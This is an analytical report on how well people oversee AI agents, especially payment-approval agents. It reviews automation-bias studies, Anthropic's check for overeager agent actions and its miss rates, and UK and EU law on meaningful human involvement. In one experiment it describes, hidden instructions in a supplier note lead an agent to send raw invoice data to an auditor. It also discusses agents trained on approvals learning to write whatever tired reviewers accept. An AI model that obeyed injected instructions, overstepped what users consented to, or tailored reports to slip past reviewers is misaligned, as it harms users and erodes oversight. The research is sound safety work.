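Risk-tiered approval is meant to focus reviewers' attention on the riskiest actions. In AWS's proposed baseline, an agent can read data without approval but needs one reviewer to approve low-risk changes. Financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders require stricter approval, such as several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. Because approvers get fewer requests, they have more time for each.

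This baseline helps less with an agent that only prepares payments, because everything it proposes is a financial transaction, so the company has to sort the payments into tiers. It might let small payments go out as a batch if the supplier has confirmed the account and the number hasn't changed since. A first payment to any new account would go to an approver, who could not release it until somebody had phoned the supplier. The €48,200 invoice would then reach her because of the changed account, which is what she needs to check. A rule based only on the amount would also send it to her, but she might well spend her time checking the purchase order instead of the account.

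This approach works only if the software can recognise which payments are risky. In the worked example, sending 40 payments to the approver was better than sending all 100 because the 40 included three of the four faulty ones. If they had included only two, she would have stopped 1.9 faulty payments, compared with 2.2 under full review. The software has to select roughly 60% of the faulty payments to improve on full review, and no person checks the ones it misses.

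Software can easily recognise a changed account number, since it only has to compare two numbers. An inflated invoice for consulting work is much harder to recognise. A supplier that an employee invented two years ago and has been paying ever since is also much harder to recognise, because its account now looks well established.

Anthropic found that reducing false alarms also made its check miss more overeager actions. The first stage, a fast filter, stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. A second stage, in which the model reasons about whatever the filter stopped, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

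In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, if a finance manager writes "please clear this month's invoices before Friday", a lenient check might treat that as consent to pay a new account she didn't know about.

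AWS and Anthropic disagree about what should do the sorting. AWS is wary of hostile text and wants fixed rules to make the final decision. Anthropic uses a language model but keeps most of the hostile text out of its input. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files that the agent read or the agent's own arguments. The thief's email therefore couldn't mislead the model about the new account, but the model also couldn't detect that the account number came from an email. Anthropic accepts this loss of information in return for protection against manipulation. For payments, a fixed rule that compares account numbers seems a better way to catch the thief's account, and a model could then look for risks that are harder to define.

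Anthropic doesn't recommend relying on the check alone when the stakes are high. It concedes in its engineering post that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and in the later announcement it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But its experiment suggests that few people review carefully for long.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

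An approver's fatigue may pass overnight, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approvers also suffer a lasting loss, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when the machine fails and she has to take over.

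According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents make this worse because they produce more steps than anyone can follow and require the same person to both use and supervise the system. People respond by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. People also get less practice in looking for evidence and questioning what they read, and new employees may never learn these skills.

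A clerk who has entered a supplier's invoices for years knows roughly what they cost and who usually calls about them. She might notice something odd about the €48,200 payment without being able to say what. Her successor, who has only approved the agent's drafts, would have much less to compare it with.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train their agents on them, the agents will learn to write whatever tired people approve. That would favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, such as "matches purchase order, approved supplier". The danger is real in principle, because a company that trains on approvals can't tell which ones were carefully considered. But the paper presents the loop as a potential problem and doesn't show that any developer of payment agents has created it.

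The paper answers three opposing views. One is that the effects are modest and will fade as people get used to agents, much as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for users to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. The difference from search engines is real, but the evidence for lasting damage is still thin. Much of it comes from self-reports and studies of other tasks, such as an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The decline in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so it doesn't show that anyone had lost a skill.

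Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the view that better tools will solve the problem, but they point out that people rarely study explanations in detail and that an explanation can itself be wrong or bias the reader. Nor can any screen design fix a workload that is too large. For payments, Mitchell and colleagues may underestimate what tools can do. An approver needs little expertise to see that two account numbers differ, or to phone a supplier on its old number. Lost expertise matters more for the inflated consulting invoice, where the approver has to know what such work normally costs.

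The third view is that people won't need to supervise agents once developers have reliably aligned them with what users want. Mitchell and colleagues object that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that training on users' preferences depends on the judgement of the same tired people. A simpler objection is that even a perfectly aligned agent would pay the thief if it relied on the altered record.

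Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people stay competent by regularly doing the underlying task without AI, rotating between jobs, and sometimes recording their own view before they see the agent's. They also want approvals to come from people who don't benefit from them. An accounts department could have each approver prepare a dozen payments by hand every month, which might take a few hours. Mitchell and colleagues don't test whether that would be enough, and they acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

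## Experiments on people who check another's work

Experiments can help show whether a reviewer was careless or had little chance of noticing an error, because the researchers know which items are faulty and control what each reviewer sees. Records of how people answer confirmation prompts can't show this. Many experiments concern automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. In the experiments closest to payment approval, people judged loan applications, checked figures from company reports or reviewed card purchases for fraud. None of these had an accounts department review payments drafted by an AI agent.

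### How strongly wrong advice pulls a reviewer

A machine's mistakes can mislead experts too. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, summarises a 2023 study in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

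*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people each judged ten loan applications from details such as income, loan amount and credit history. Participants first recorded their own decision on whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw an AI's prediction, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. Without the first decision, researchers could not tell how the advice changed a person's mind.

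One group of 61 participants saw the AI's prediction with no explanation. On average, they kept their own answer 57% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong, but switched to the AI's answer only 35% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right. Each participant saw only about three wrong predictions, so many of the individual rates behind these averages are based on one or two decisions. Comparisons between groups are therefore more informative than any single figure.

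A recommendation may influence reviewers more if they see it before forming their own view, because of anchoring, the influence of an initial suggestion. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they saw it before making their own. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, cite a study that found stronger anchoring when people had less time to decide. Everybody in the loan experiment decided before seeing the recommendation, so it can't show how much the order matters, but people still often gave up right answers they had already committed to.

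### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

He and colleagues gave the other four groups explanations of the AI's predictions. One group could browse a dashboard of charts, such as one showing which details had counted most. Another got the same material from a chatbot with fixed questions. A third used a version of this chatbot that steered them towards the three details they had named as decisive in their own judgement. The last group could ask a GPT-4 chatbot anything.

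| What came with the prediction | Agreed with the AI | Correct decisions | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Took right advice after a wrong answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% | 62% | 57% | 35% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 86% | 65% | 29% | 50% | 34 min |
| Chatbot with fixed questions | 89% | 67% | 23% | 60% | 52 min |
| Chatbot steered to the user's reasons | 85% | 64% | 26% | 52% | 45 min |
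| GPT-4 chatbot | 89% | 63% | 11% | 48% | 62 min |

Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more often, but none significantly improved their accuracy. People accepted more of the right advice, though the increase was statistically significant only for the chatbot with fixed questions. They also gave up more of their own right answers. The GPT-4 group took almost three times as long as the group without explanations and kept a right answer only 11% of the time. It was also the worst of the groups with explanations at identifying which details had influenced the AI's advice. He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. They added the GPT-4 group after registering their study plan, so its results are more tentative than the others.

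Across all groups, participants were right 64.5% of the time, whereas copying every AI prediction would have scored 70%. A company that judged its reviewers by overall accuracy would conclude that they should defer to the AI more, even though their job is to catch its mistakes.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern with prose explanations written by a language model. They had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive tone.

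Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and the increase was about as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The comparison of right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so it needs repeating. The extremely persuasive explanations didn't produce the most agreement, perhaps because people found them overdone. A bland, factual summary, which is what most payment software offers, may therefore be more of a problem than a highly persuasive one.

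Not every study finds that explanations increase reliance. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analysis written by a language model made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) even reports a large benefit. Its participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer scored 48.5%. Those who also saw its explanation agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, which gives:

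0.60 × 89.2% + 0.40 × 47.5% = 72.5%

Only this group beat the model, though it still missed over half of the model's mistakes. Explanations by human experts helped less, with a score of 55.5%.

The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can test each step of an explanation against the text. A student's exam result depends on much that isn't in a table of twelve facts about her, so even a careful reader can't tell whether the explanation is any good. If this is right, the line "matches purchase order" should help an approver who has the order open beside it. The approver can't check "approved supplier" this way unless the screen shows who approved the bank account, and when.

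### What happened when fraud analysts reviewed real purchases

The study closest to payments, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), is older and didn't use a language model. An online retailer's software approved card purchases with a low risk score, rejected those with a high one, and sent the uncertain cases to analysts. The study tested whether explanations of the score helped three of these analysts, and it reported a gain in accuracy. But the researchers had resampled the data so that half of the purchases were fraudulent, and they counted every mistake equally.

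*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with the same analysts in a more realistic setting. It used purchases from 2019 that the analysts hadn't seen, and kept the actual fraud rate among reviewed purchases, 15%. Analysts could also escalate a case to a senior colleague, as they did at work. Each condition covered 500 purchases. Some conditions used random or irrelevant explanations, to check whether the content of the real ones made a difference.

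Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the share of revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer:

revenue lost = 1 − realised revenue ÷ possible revenue

By this measure, approving a fraudulent $2,000 purchase is forty times as bad as approving a fraudulent $50 one. The formula also penalizes the analyst for blocking an honest customer, who may then shop elsewhere. The study found no evidence that adding explanations to the purchase data and risk score helped. It changed several conditions at once, so it can't show which one made the earlier benefit disappear, and three analysts are too few to represent the profession. Still, it is a good reason to distrust a vendor's test in which half the payments are fraudulent and a €50 mistake counts as much as a €48,200 one.

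### Organising the evidence instead of arguing for an answer

An approver may gain more from better evidence than from an explanation of the agent's conclusion. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, with 80 unpaid volunteers who approved or refused actions proposed by an agent, some of them in procurement. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into a file, "report.csv", and ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so an approver who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

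Each participant saw six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones on one of four screens. The simplest gave a short description of the action. The next added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of what the agent had done. The last contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones in a statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The statement didn't show whether this broke the user's instruction. All the facts came from software that recorded the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account.

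| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Difference | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 36.7 points | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 46.7 points | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 55.0 points | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised | 75.8% | 14.2% | 61.7 points | 33.2 s |

The volunteers with more evidence refused more requests, both safe and unsafe, but the difference column shows that they also became better at telling the two apart. A rise in refusals alone wouldn't show this, because a reviewer who refused half of all requests at random would stop half of the unsafe ones but have a difference of zero.

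Most of the improvement came from providing the evidence at all. The further gain from organising it is uncertain, because only 20 people used each screen. After adjustment, the organised screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each screen. The study also assumed that the organised statements were correct, and nobody yet knows whether reviewers would notice a false one. When Hossain and colleagues separately tested the software meant to produce the statements, it flagged 107 of 120 violations.

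Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than a finance department would see. Suppose that 4 payments in 1,000 are faulty and that people refuse at the same rates as in the experiment. With the short description, they would stop 1.8 faulty payments and refuse 83 sound ones. With organised evidence, they would stop 3.0 and refuse 141. If each needless refusal led to a five-minute phone call, the 58 extra calls would take nearly five hours and stop about one more faulty payment. That would be worth the time for a payment of €48,200 but not for a €200 invoice. In practice, people would probably refuse fewer payments, both faulty and sound, as they got used to seeing sound ones.

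People can also reject good advice for poor reasons. Beck and colleagues cite findings that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it does better than people overall. An approver who caught the agent misreading one invoice might refuse sound payments for the next week, and a manager who judged her by her number of refusals would mistake this for vigilance.

### Whether more time or effort improves detection

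Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted faults in a coding agent's work and watched 36 people with at least basic programming skills check it. Each person had six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed the task's automatic tests in two, and passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements in the other two. The instructions had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

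Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent faults for which there was a result, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An approver's manager could therefore infer very little from her confidence in the €48,200 payment. Better tools may make the problem worse. According to Hossain and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster also gave them more false confidence.

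Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference doesn't show that reviewers just need to slow down, because those who found a fault also had to spend time repairing it. The time spent without typing is more suggestive. It was 62% of the total for people who resolved a fault and 43% for those who missed it, and they may have been reading and thinking. Programming skill also seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

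A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with failed tests, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are tiny and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, an approver might not be much more alert the day after a fraud scare.

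A forced pause doesn't guarantee that people check the work carefully. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, explanations appeared word by word, and the answer buttons appeared only once the text was complete. People who saw these explanations still followed wrong predictions more often than the group without explanations. The experiment can't show the effect of the pause alone, because the delay came with a text that supported the prediction. A pause of three or thirty seconds might well have the same result if people spend it rereading the agent's summary.

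Some designs, called "cognitive forcing functions", push people to think before they accept an AI's advice. He and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which these designs reduced over-reliance. But the steered chatbot in the loan study, which He and colleagues based on a similar idea, was no better than the ordinary one at helping people keep a right answer. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which some measures also reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions. Forcing people to think probably helps in some tasks, but nobody has shown that it helps people who approve payments.

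The effect on approvers' goodwill is also hard to estimate. Hossain's volunteers rated their workload at 43 on a standard scale when they had organised evidence, against 27 with the short description. They did this for about 20 minutes, whereas an approver who has to use such a screen every working day may come to resent it and look for a way around it.

Requiring extra work whenever people flag an error can even make them miss more errors. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people in the United States check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, a task much like comparing an agent's draft with an invoice. Participants who had to correct each figure they flagged as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

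Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors. Their overall accuracy was also higher, so they weren't just rejecting everything. Sceptics may differ from other people in other ways, so teaching someone to be sceptical might not have the same effect. The AI was simulated, and each person checked only ten figures, too few to show how people would perform after a month.

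### Primed and independent checks in hospitals

Hospitals have used second checkers for much longer. Before a patient receives certain medicines, one nurse prepares the dose and another verifies it. A check is primed if the first nurse's information or behaviour influences the second, for example when the first nurse reads out the dose she has calculated. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the doctor's original order and compares her own result with the prepared medicine.

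*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, describes an observational study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. Most were primed, meaning that the second nurse was given information that could influence the check, and primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. A hospital that counted only signatures would have seen high compliance and missed the lack of independence.

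The study included so few independent checks that it could hardly measure how well they work. It also did not randomly assign medicines to different kinds of check. If nurses took more care with patients they worried about, a comparison of error rates might miss some of the benefit of double-checking. The review recommends independent checks on the principle that two people who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. That principle can fail when the people checking already share a false belief, as Citibank's three reviewers did.

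Other evidence on double-checking is mixed. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison with 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. That is 29% fewer errors, but about 1,160 extra checks for each error avoided, and the researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to say whether two checkers do better than one. Most of the studies it covered didn't define independent checking or examine whether nurses did it, so they may mostly have tested primed checks.

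People can miss an error even when they check the right item. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses had a chance to catch 29 errors at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses had checked the step that was wrong and missed the error. These were staged emergencies, so the nurses were under far more pressure than someone paying invoices.

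When reviewers have all seen the same suggestion, their agreement is also poor evidence that they are right. Beck and colleagues point out that studies often judge the quality of reviewed data by how far the reviewers agree, which overstates the quality in such cases.

### When the approver reads the summary before the invoice

Applying these results to payments is inference. The approver of the €48,200 payment resembles the second nurse in a primed check, because she reads the agent's conclusion before looking at anything else. She will probably verify what the summary mentions, find that the purchase order does match, and feel more confident for having checked. The loan and prediction experiments suggest that a longer or better-written summary would make her more likely to approve, even if the summary were wrong.

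A better screen would probably start with the payment details and the supplier's payment history, and ask the approver whether the account has changed. It would show the agent's summary only after she answers. This might add half a minute. But many people in the loan study dropped a right answer once they saw the AI's, so if she answers that the account has changed, the payment should wait for the phone call, whatever she then reads in the summary.

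The emissions experiment suggests that holding a payment should also be easy for her. If approving takes one click but refusing means filling in a form and phoning the supplier, she is better off not noticing a problem. A colleague could phone the supplier, and the form could wait until there is an answer.

Showing her the invoice before the summary would do little in this case, because if the thief had altered the invoice too, she would anchor on his account number.

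## The legal test of meaningful human involvement

Reviewers who accept most of what a machine proposes pose a problem for any law that restricts decisions made by machines alone. If every click by a person counted as human involvement, a company could avoid the restriction by paying somebody to click, and an applicant the software had refused a loan would be no better off. Data protection law therefore had to distinguish real review from token review. UK law treats a decision about a person as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and if the decision affects her significantly, the organisation must give her several safeguards.

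Most supplier payments fall outside these rules. But regulators have had to specify what a reviewer should do, whereas payment law mostly covers who approved a payment and for how much.

### Article 22A of the UK GDPR

The UK GDPR is the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the regulation's rules on automated decisions, replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

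Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person, such as refusing her a visa, or a similarly serious effect, such as refusing her credit online. If a decision is both solely automated and significant, the organisation must tell the person about it, let her make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention. Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health data.

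Under these articles, people can demand that a person look at their case if software alone decided it. They have no such right if the case got a hurried review that barely counts as meaningful, even if the reviewer added nothing. Organisations therefore have a reason to call their reviews meaningful.

The legislation doesn't define "meaningful", so much depends on how the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, interprets it. The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version would follow in the summer, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, dated 13 November 2026, still lists the guidance as forthcoming, so the criteria may change. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. Mondaq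 doesn't expect the code to take effect before 2027.

### What the ICO expects of a reviewer

The ICO's draft chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives a non-exhaustive list of criteria for meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). A reviewer should assess the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome. She should be able to influence the decision and have the discretion and authority to alter it. She should have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and she should take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

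The chapter doesn't explain how the ability to influence an outcome differs from the authority to alter it. A natural reading is that ability means being able to act in practice, and authority means having the organisation's permission. An approver who receives two hundred payments five minutes before the software releases them has the authority to refuse them but hardly the ability. If an approver's manager has told her never to use the "decline" button, she is able to refuse a payment but doesn't have permission to.

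Someone has to review the decision before the organisation applies it to the individual. For example, the ICO finds no meaningful human involvement when a bank's software sets customers' credit limits in real time and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO also doesn't count the work of people who design the system, since they finish long before anyone decides a particular case, or of people who only enter the data.

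Spot checks aren't enough either. If a manager carefully checks every twentieth decision, the other 95% remain solely automated. She may learn a lot about the software's accuracy, but that doesn't help the people whose files she never opened. The ICO wants reviewers to apply the criteria every time they make a decision about someone, and organisations to record how the reviewer was involved.

One of the ICO's examples of a sufficient review requires fairly little of the reviewer. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO does not say what she checked. She may have considered whether the employee had permission to start late, which would have added information the system lacked. But if she only confirmed that the system had counted the late arrivals correctly, she would have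 missed an error such as a clock running ten minutes fast.

### Employers who overlooked their own automated decisions

Organisations can fail this test without noticing. The ICO talked to about 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers with automated recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Chambers adds that employers did not realise this or know which safeguards they needed.

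The finding is tentative because thirty employers can't represent the whole country, and "many" and "likely" don't give a rate. But the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

An employer could easily make this mistake. Suppose software ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 applications. She would truthfully say that she reviews candidates herself, but the software alone has rejected 380 people. Someone who approves payments is in a similar position if the agent decides which messages count as invoices.

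### SCHUFA and the lenders who relied on its scores

The EU has kept the stricter approach. Article 22 of its GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, except when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then the organisation must protect the person's rights, as Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, such as by having an employee routinely apply whatever the machine produces.

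The EU's Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked for an explanation of the score, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and treated the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

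The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA claimed it had made no decision.

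A similar gap can exist between an agent and an approver. The agent only drafts the payment, but the approver's only explanation for why it goes to this account may be that the agent proposed it. If she approves whatever the agent recommends, the real decision about the €48,200 was made when the agent copied the account number from the altered record.

The ruling doesn't cover supplier payments, and British courts need not follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU. It also leaves open how strongly someone may rely on a score. A lender's high rate of agreement with the score would not settle this, as with the acceptance rates for agents' recommendations. One would have to look at the cases where other information conflicted with the score.

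### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

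These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Knowing about automation bias may not protect people from it. In the study of radiologists that the European Data Protection Supervisor summarised in its 2025 paper on human oversight, wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists. A warning above every payment that the agent can make mistakes would probably protect an approver even less than the "stop sign" protected Citibank's checker.

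For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This four-eyes rule explicitly requires the separation that many hospitals' double checks lack in practice.

### Which financial decisions the rules cover

The British and EU rules on automated decisions protect individuals, so they normally don't cover a payment from one company to another. A payables agent isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list either. The €48,200 approval could therefore be completely mechanical without breaching any of these provisions.

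The rules clearly matter when an agent helps a public authority decide whether someone is entitled to housing support. The ICO gives the calculation of social security payments by an automated system as an example of a significant automated decision. The AI Act also treats systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. The official who approves the agent's recommendations would need to meet the ICO's criteria for each claimant, or the authority would have to provide the safeguards.

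The ICO says that freezing a bank account because of suspected fraud can also be a significant decision. A freeze may leave one customer unable to pay her rent but have less effect on another who has savings elsewhere. If a bank can't reliably tell such customers apart, the ICO recommends safeguards for all of them. By contrast, the AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes systems used to detect financial fraud.

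A bank may face several questions under these rules if it wrongly freezes an honest person's account, but none if it sends €48,200 to a thief. This difference makes some sense because payment law already deals with misdirected transfers, while a person whom software wrongly suspects of fraud may have no contract or refund rule to rely on. A company that wants its software to hold more suspicious payments should expect some of them to belong to honest people.

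The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million for unlawful automated decisions about drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while locked out. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about them.

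Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final decision. According to *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026), Uber also claims that people now take part in decisions to suspend drivers. Whether that would satisfy Article 22 depends on what those people do when the software flags a driver for a suspected detour to raise the fare. They might check the route and the traffic, or they might confirm the suspension because the software recommended it.

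Supplier payments may fall under these rules when the supplier is a person. Suppose an agent scores invoices from self-employed translators for fraud and refuses to pay those with high scores. A translator who depends on this customer could reasonably argue that the refusal seriously affects her finances. The ICO's draft doesn't discuss such a case, but it includes financial circumstances among the effects to consider.

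### The five criteria applied to a payment

An approver can satisfy a plausible reading of each criterion and still pay the thief:

| What the ICO expects | How the approver of the €48,200 could meet it | Why the payment could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Review while the outcome can change | The payment waits for her approval | A clerk changed the supplier's record a week earlier |
| Ability to influence the outcome | She can decline the payment | The screen gives her no reason to |
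| Authority to alter the decision | Her employer lets her refuse any payment | She has no say over who changes supplier records |
| Training to understand the system | She has completed a course on the agent | The course didn't cover where account numbers come from |
| Regard to the relevant data | She reads the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's record | The record contains the thief's account number, and the invoice may too |

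The approver's authority begins too late in this example. The ICO has started to address this problem. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator, in a call for evidence in October 2026, told organisations to assess the whole workflow instead of a single decision. Human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions isn't necessarily meaningful involvement. For payments, the company would have to consider the change to the supplier's record together with the approval, and perhaps involve a person at both points. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, promises ICO guidance on agents in spring 2027.

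Training is probably the criterion that Citibank's reviewers failed, since they misunderstood the override menu. The ICO would be right to ask about training, though if a manager had asked the three men beforehand, they would have confidently given the wrong answer. A useful course for the approver of the €48,200 payment would teach specific facts, such as that "approved supplier" means the company has approved the supplier, not that anyone has approved its current bank account. The company could then test her on a payment where the difference matters.

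The criterion on relevant data has a more basic weakness, because neither it nor the other four criteria explicitly require independent evidence. The ICO refers to the data and factors "on which the decision was based". Read literally, this means the approver checks the same invoice and record that the agent used. One could argue that the old account number is "relevant data" even if the agent ignored it, and that is the better reading for payments.

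In decisions about people, the safeguards partly make up for this. A claimant who loses her benefits because of income she never earned can give the authority information that isn't in its file. The supplier could also point out a problem with the €48,200 payment, but it will normally do so only when its money fails to arrive. An authority can unfreeze an account or pay a benefit late, though this may not undo all the harm, whereas the company may never recover a transfer to a thief. If the company phones the supplier before releasing the payment, it can hear about a problem in time to stop the transfer.

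The ICO's treatment of fixed rules also helps to clarify whether a payment that software releases without human approval can still be a human decision. If a person decides in advance which payment cards a shop accepts and the software applies that rule, the ICO regards the result as the person's decision. But if the outcome depends on the software's own evaluation of someone, it isn't a human decision just because a person designed the software.

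By analogy, when a company has confirmed a supplier's account and set a fixed monthly fee, software that pays the fee is carrying out a person's decision. But an agent that judges whether an unusual invoice looks trustworthy is making its own decision, even if a manager approved the agent's instructions beforehand. The concert-goer's mandate involves both kinds of decision, since she set the price limit and the agent chose the seat.

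### Powers that a reviewer may never use

Ability, authority and training describe what a reviewer could do, so a company can document all three for someone who approves everything without reading it. Article 14 of the AI Act is open to the same objection, since it mostly lists what overseers must be able to do.

The ICO says that the reviewer should also assess the decision and consider the data each time, and that the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. A manager who has the power to intervene but looks only at complaints does not meet this standard. The standard is still weaker than a legal duty, because the guidance is a draft and the ICO writes "should" for both the repeated review and the record. It writes "must" for the requirement that human involvement be active and more than a token gesture.

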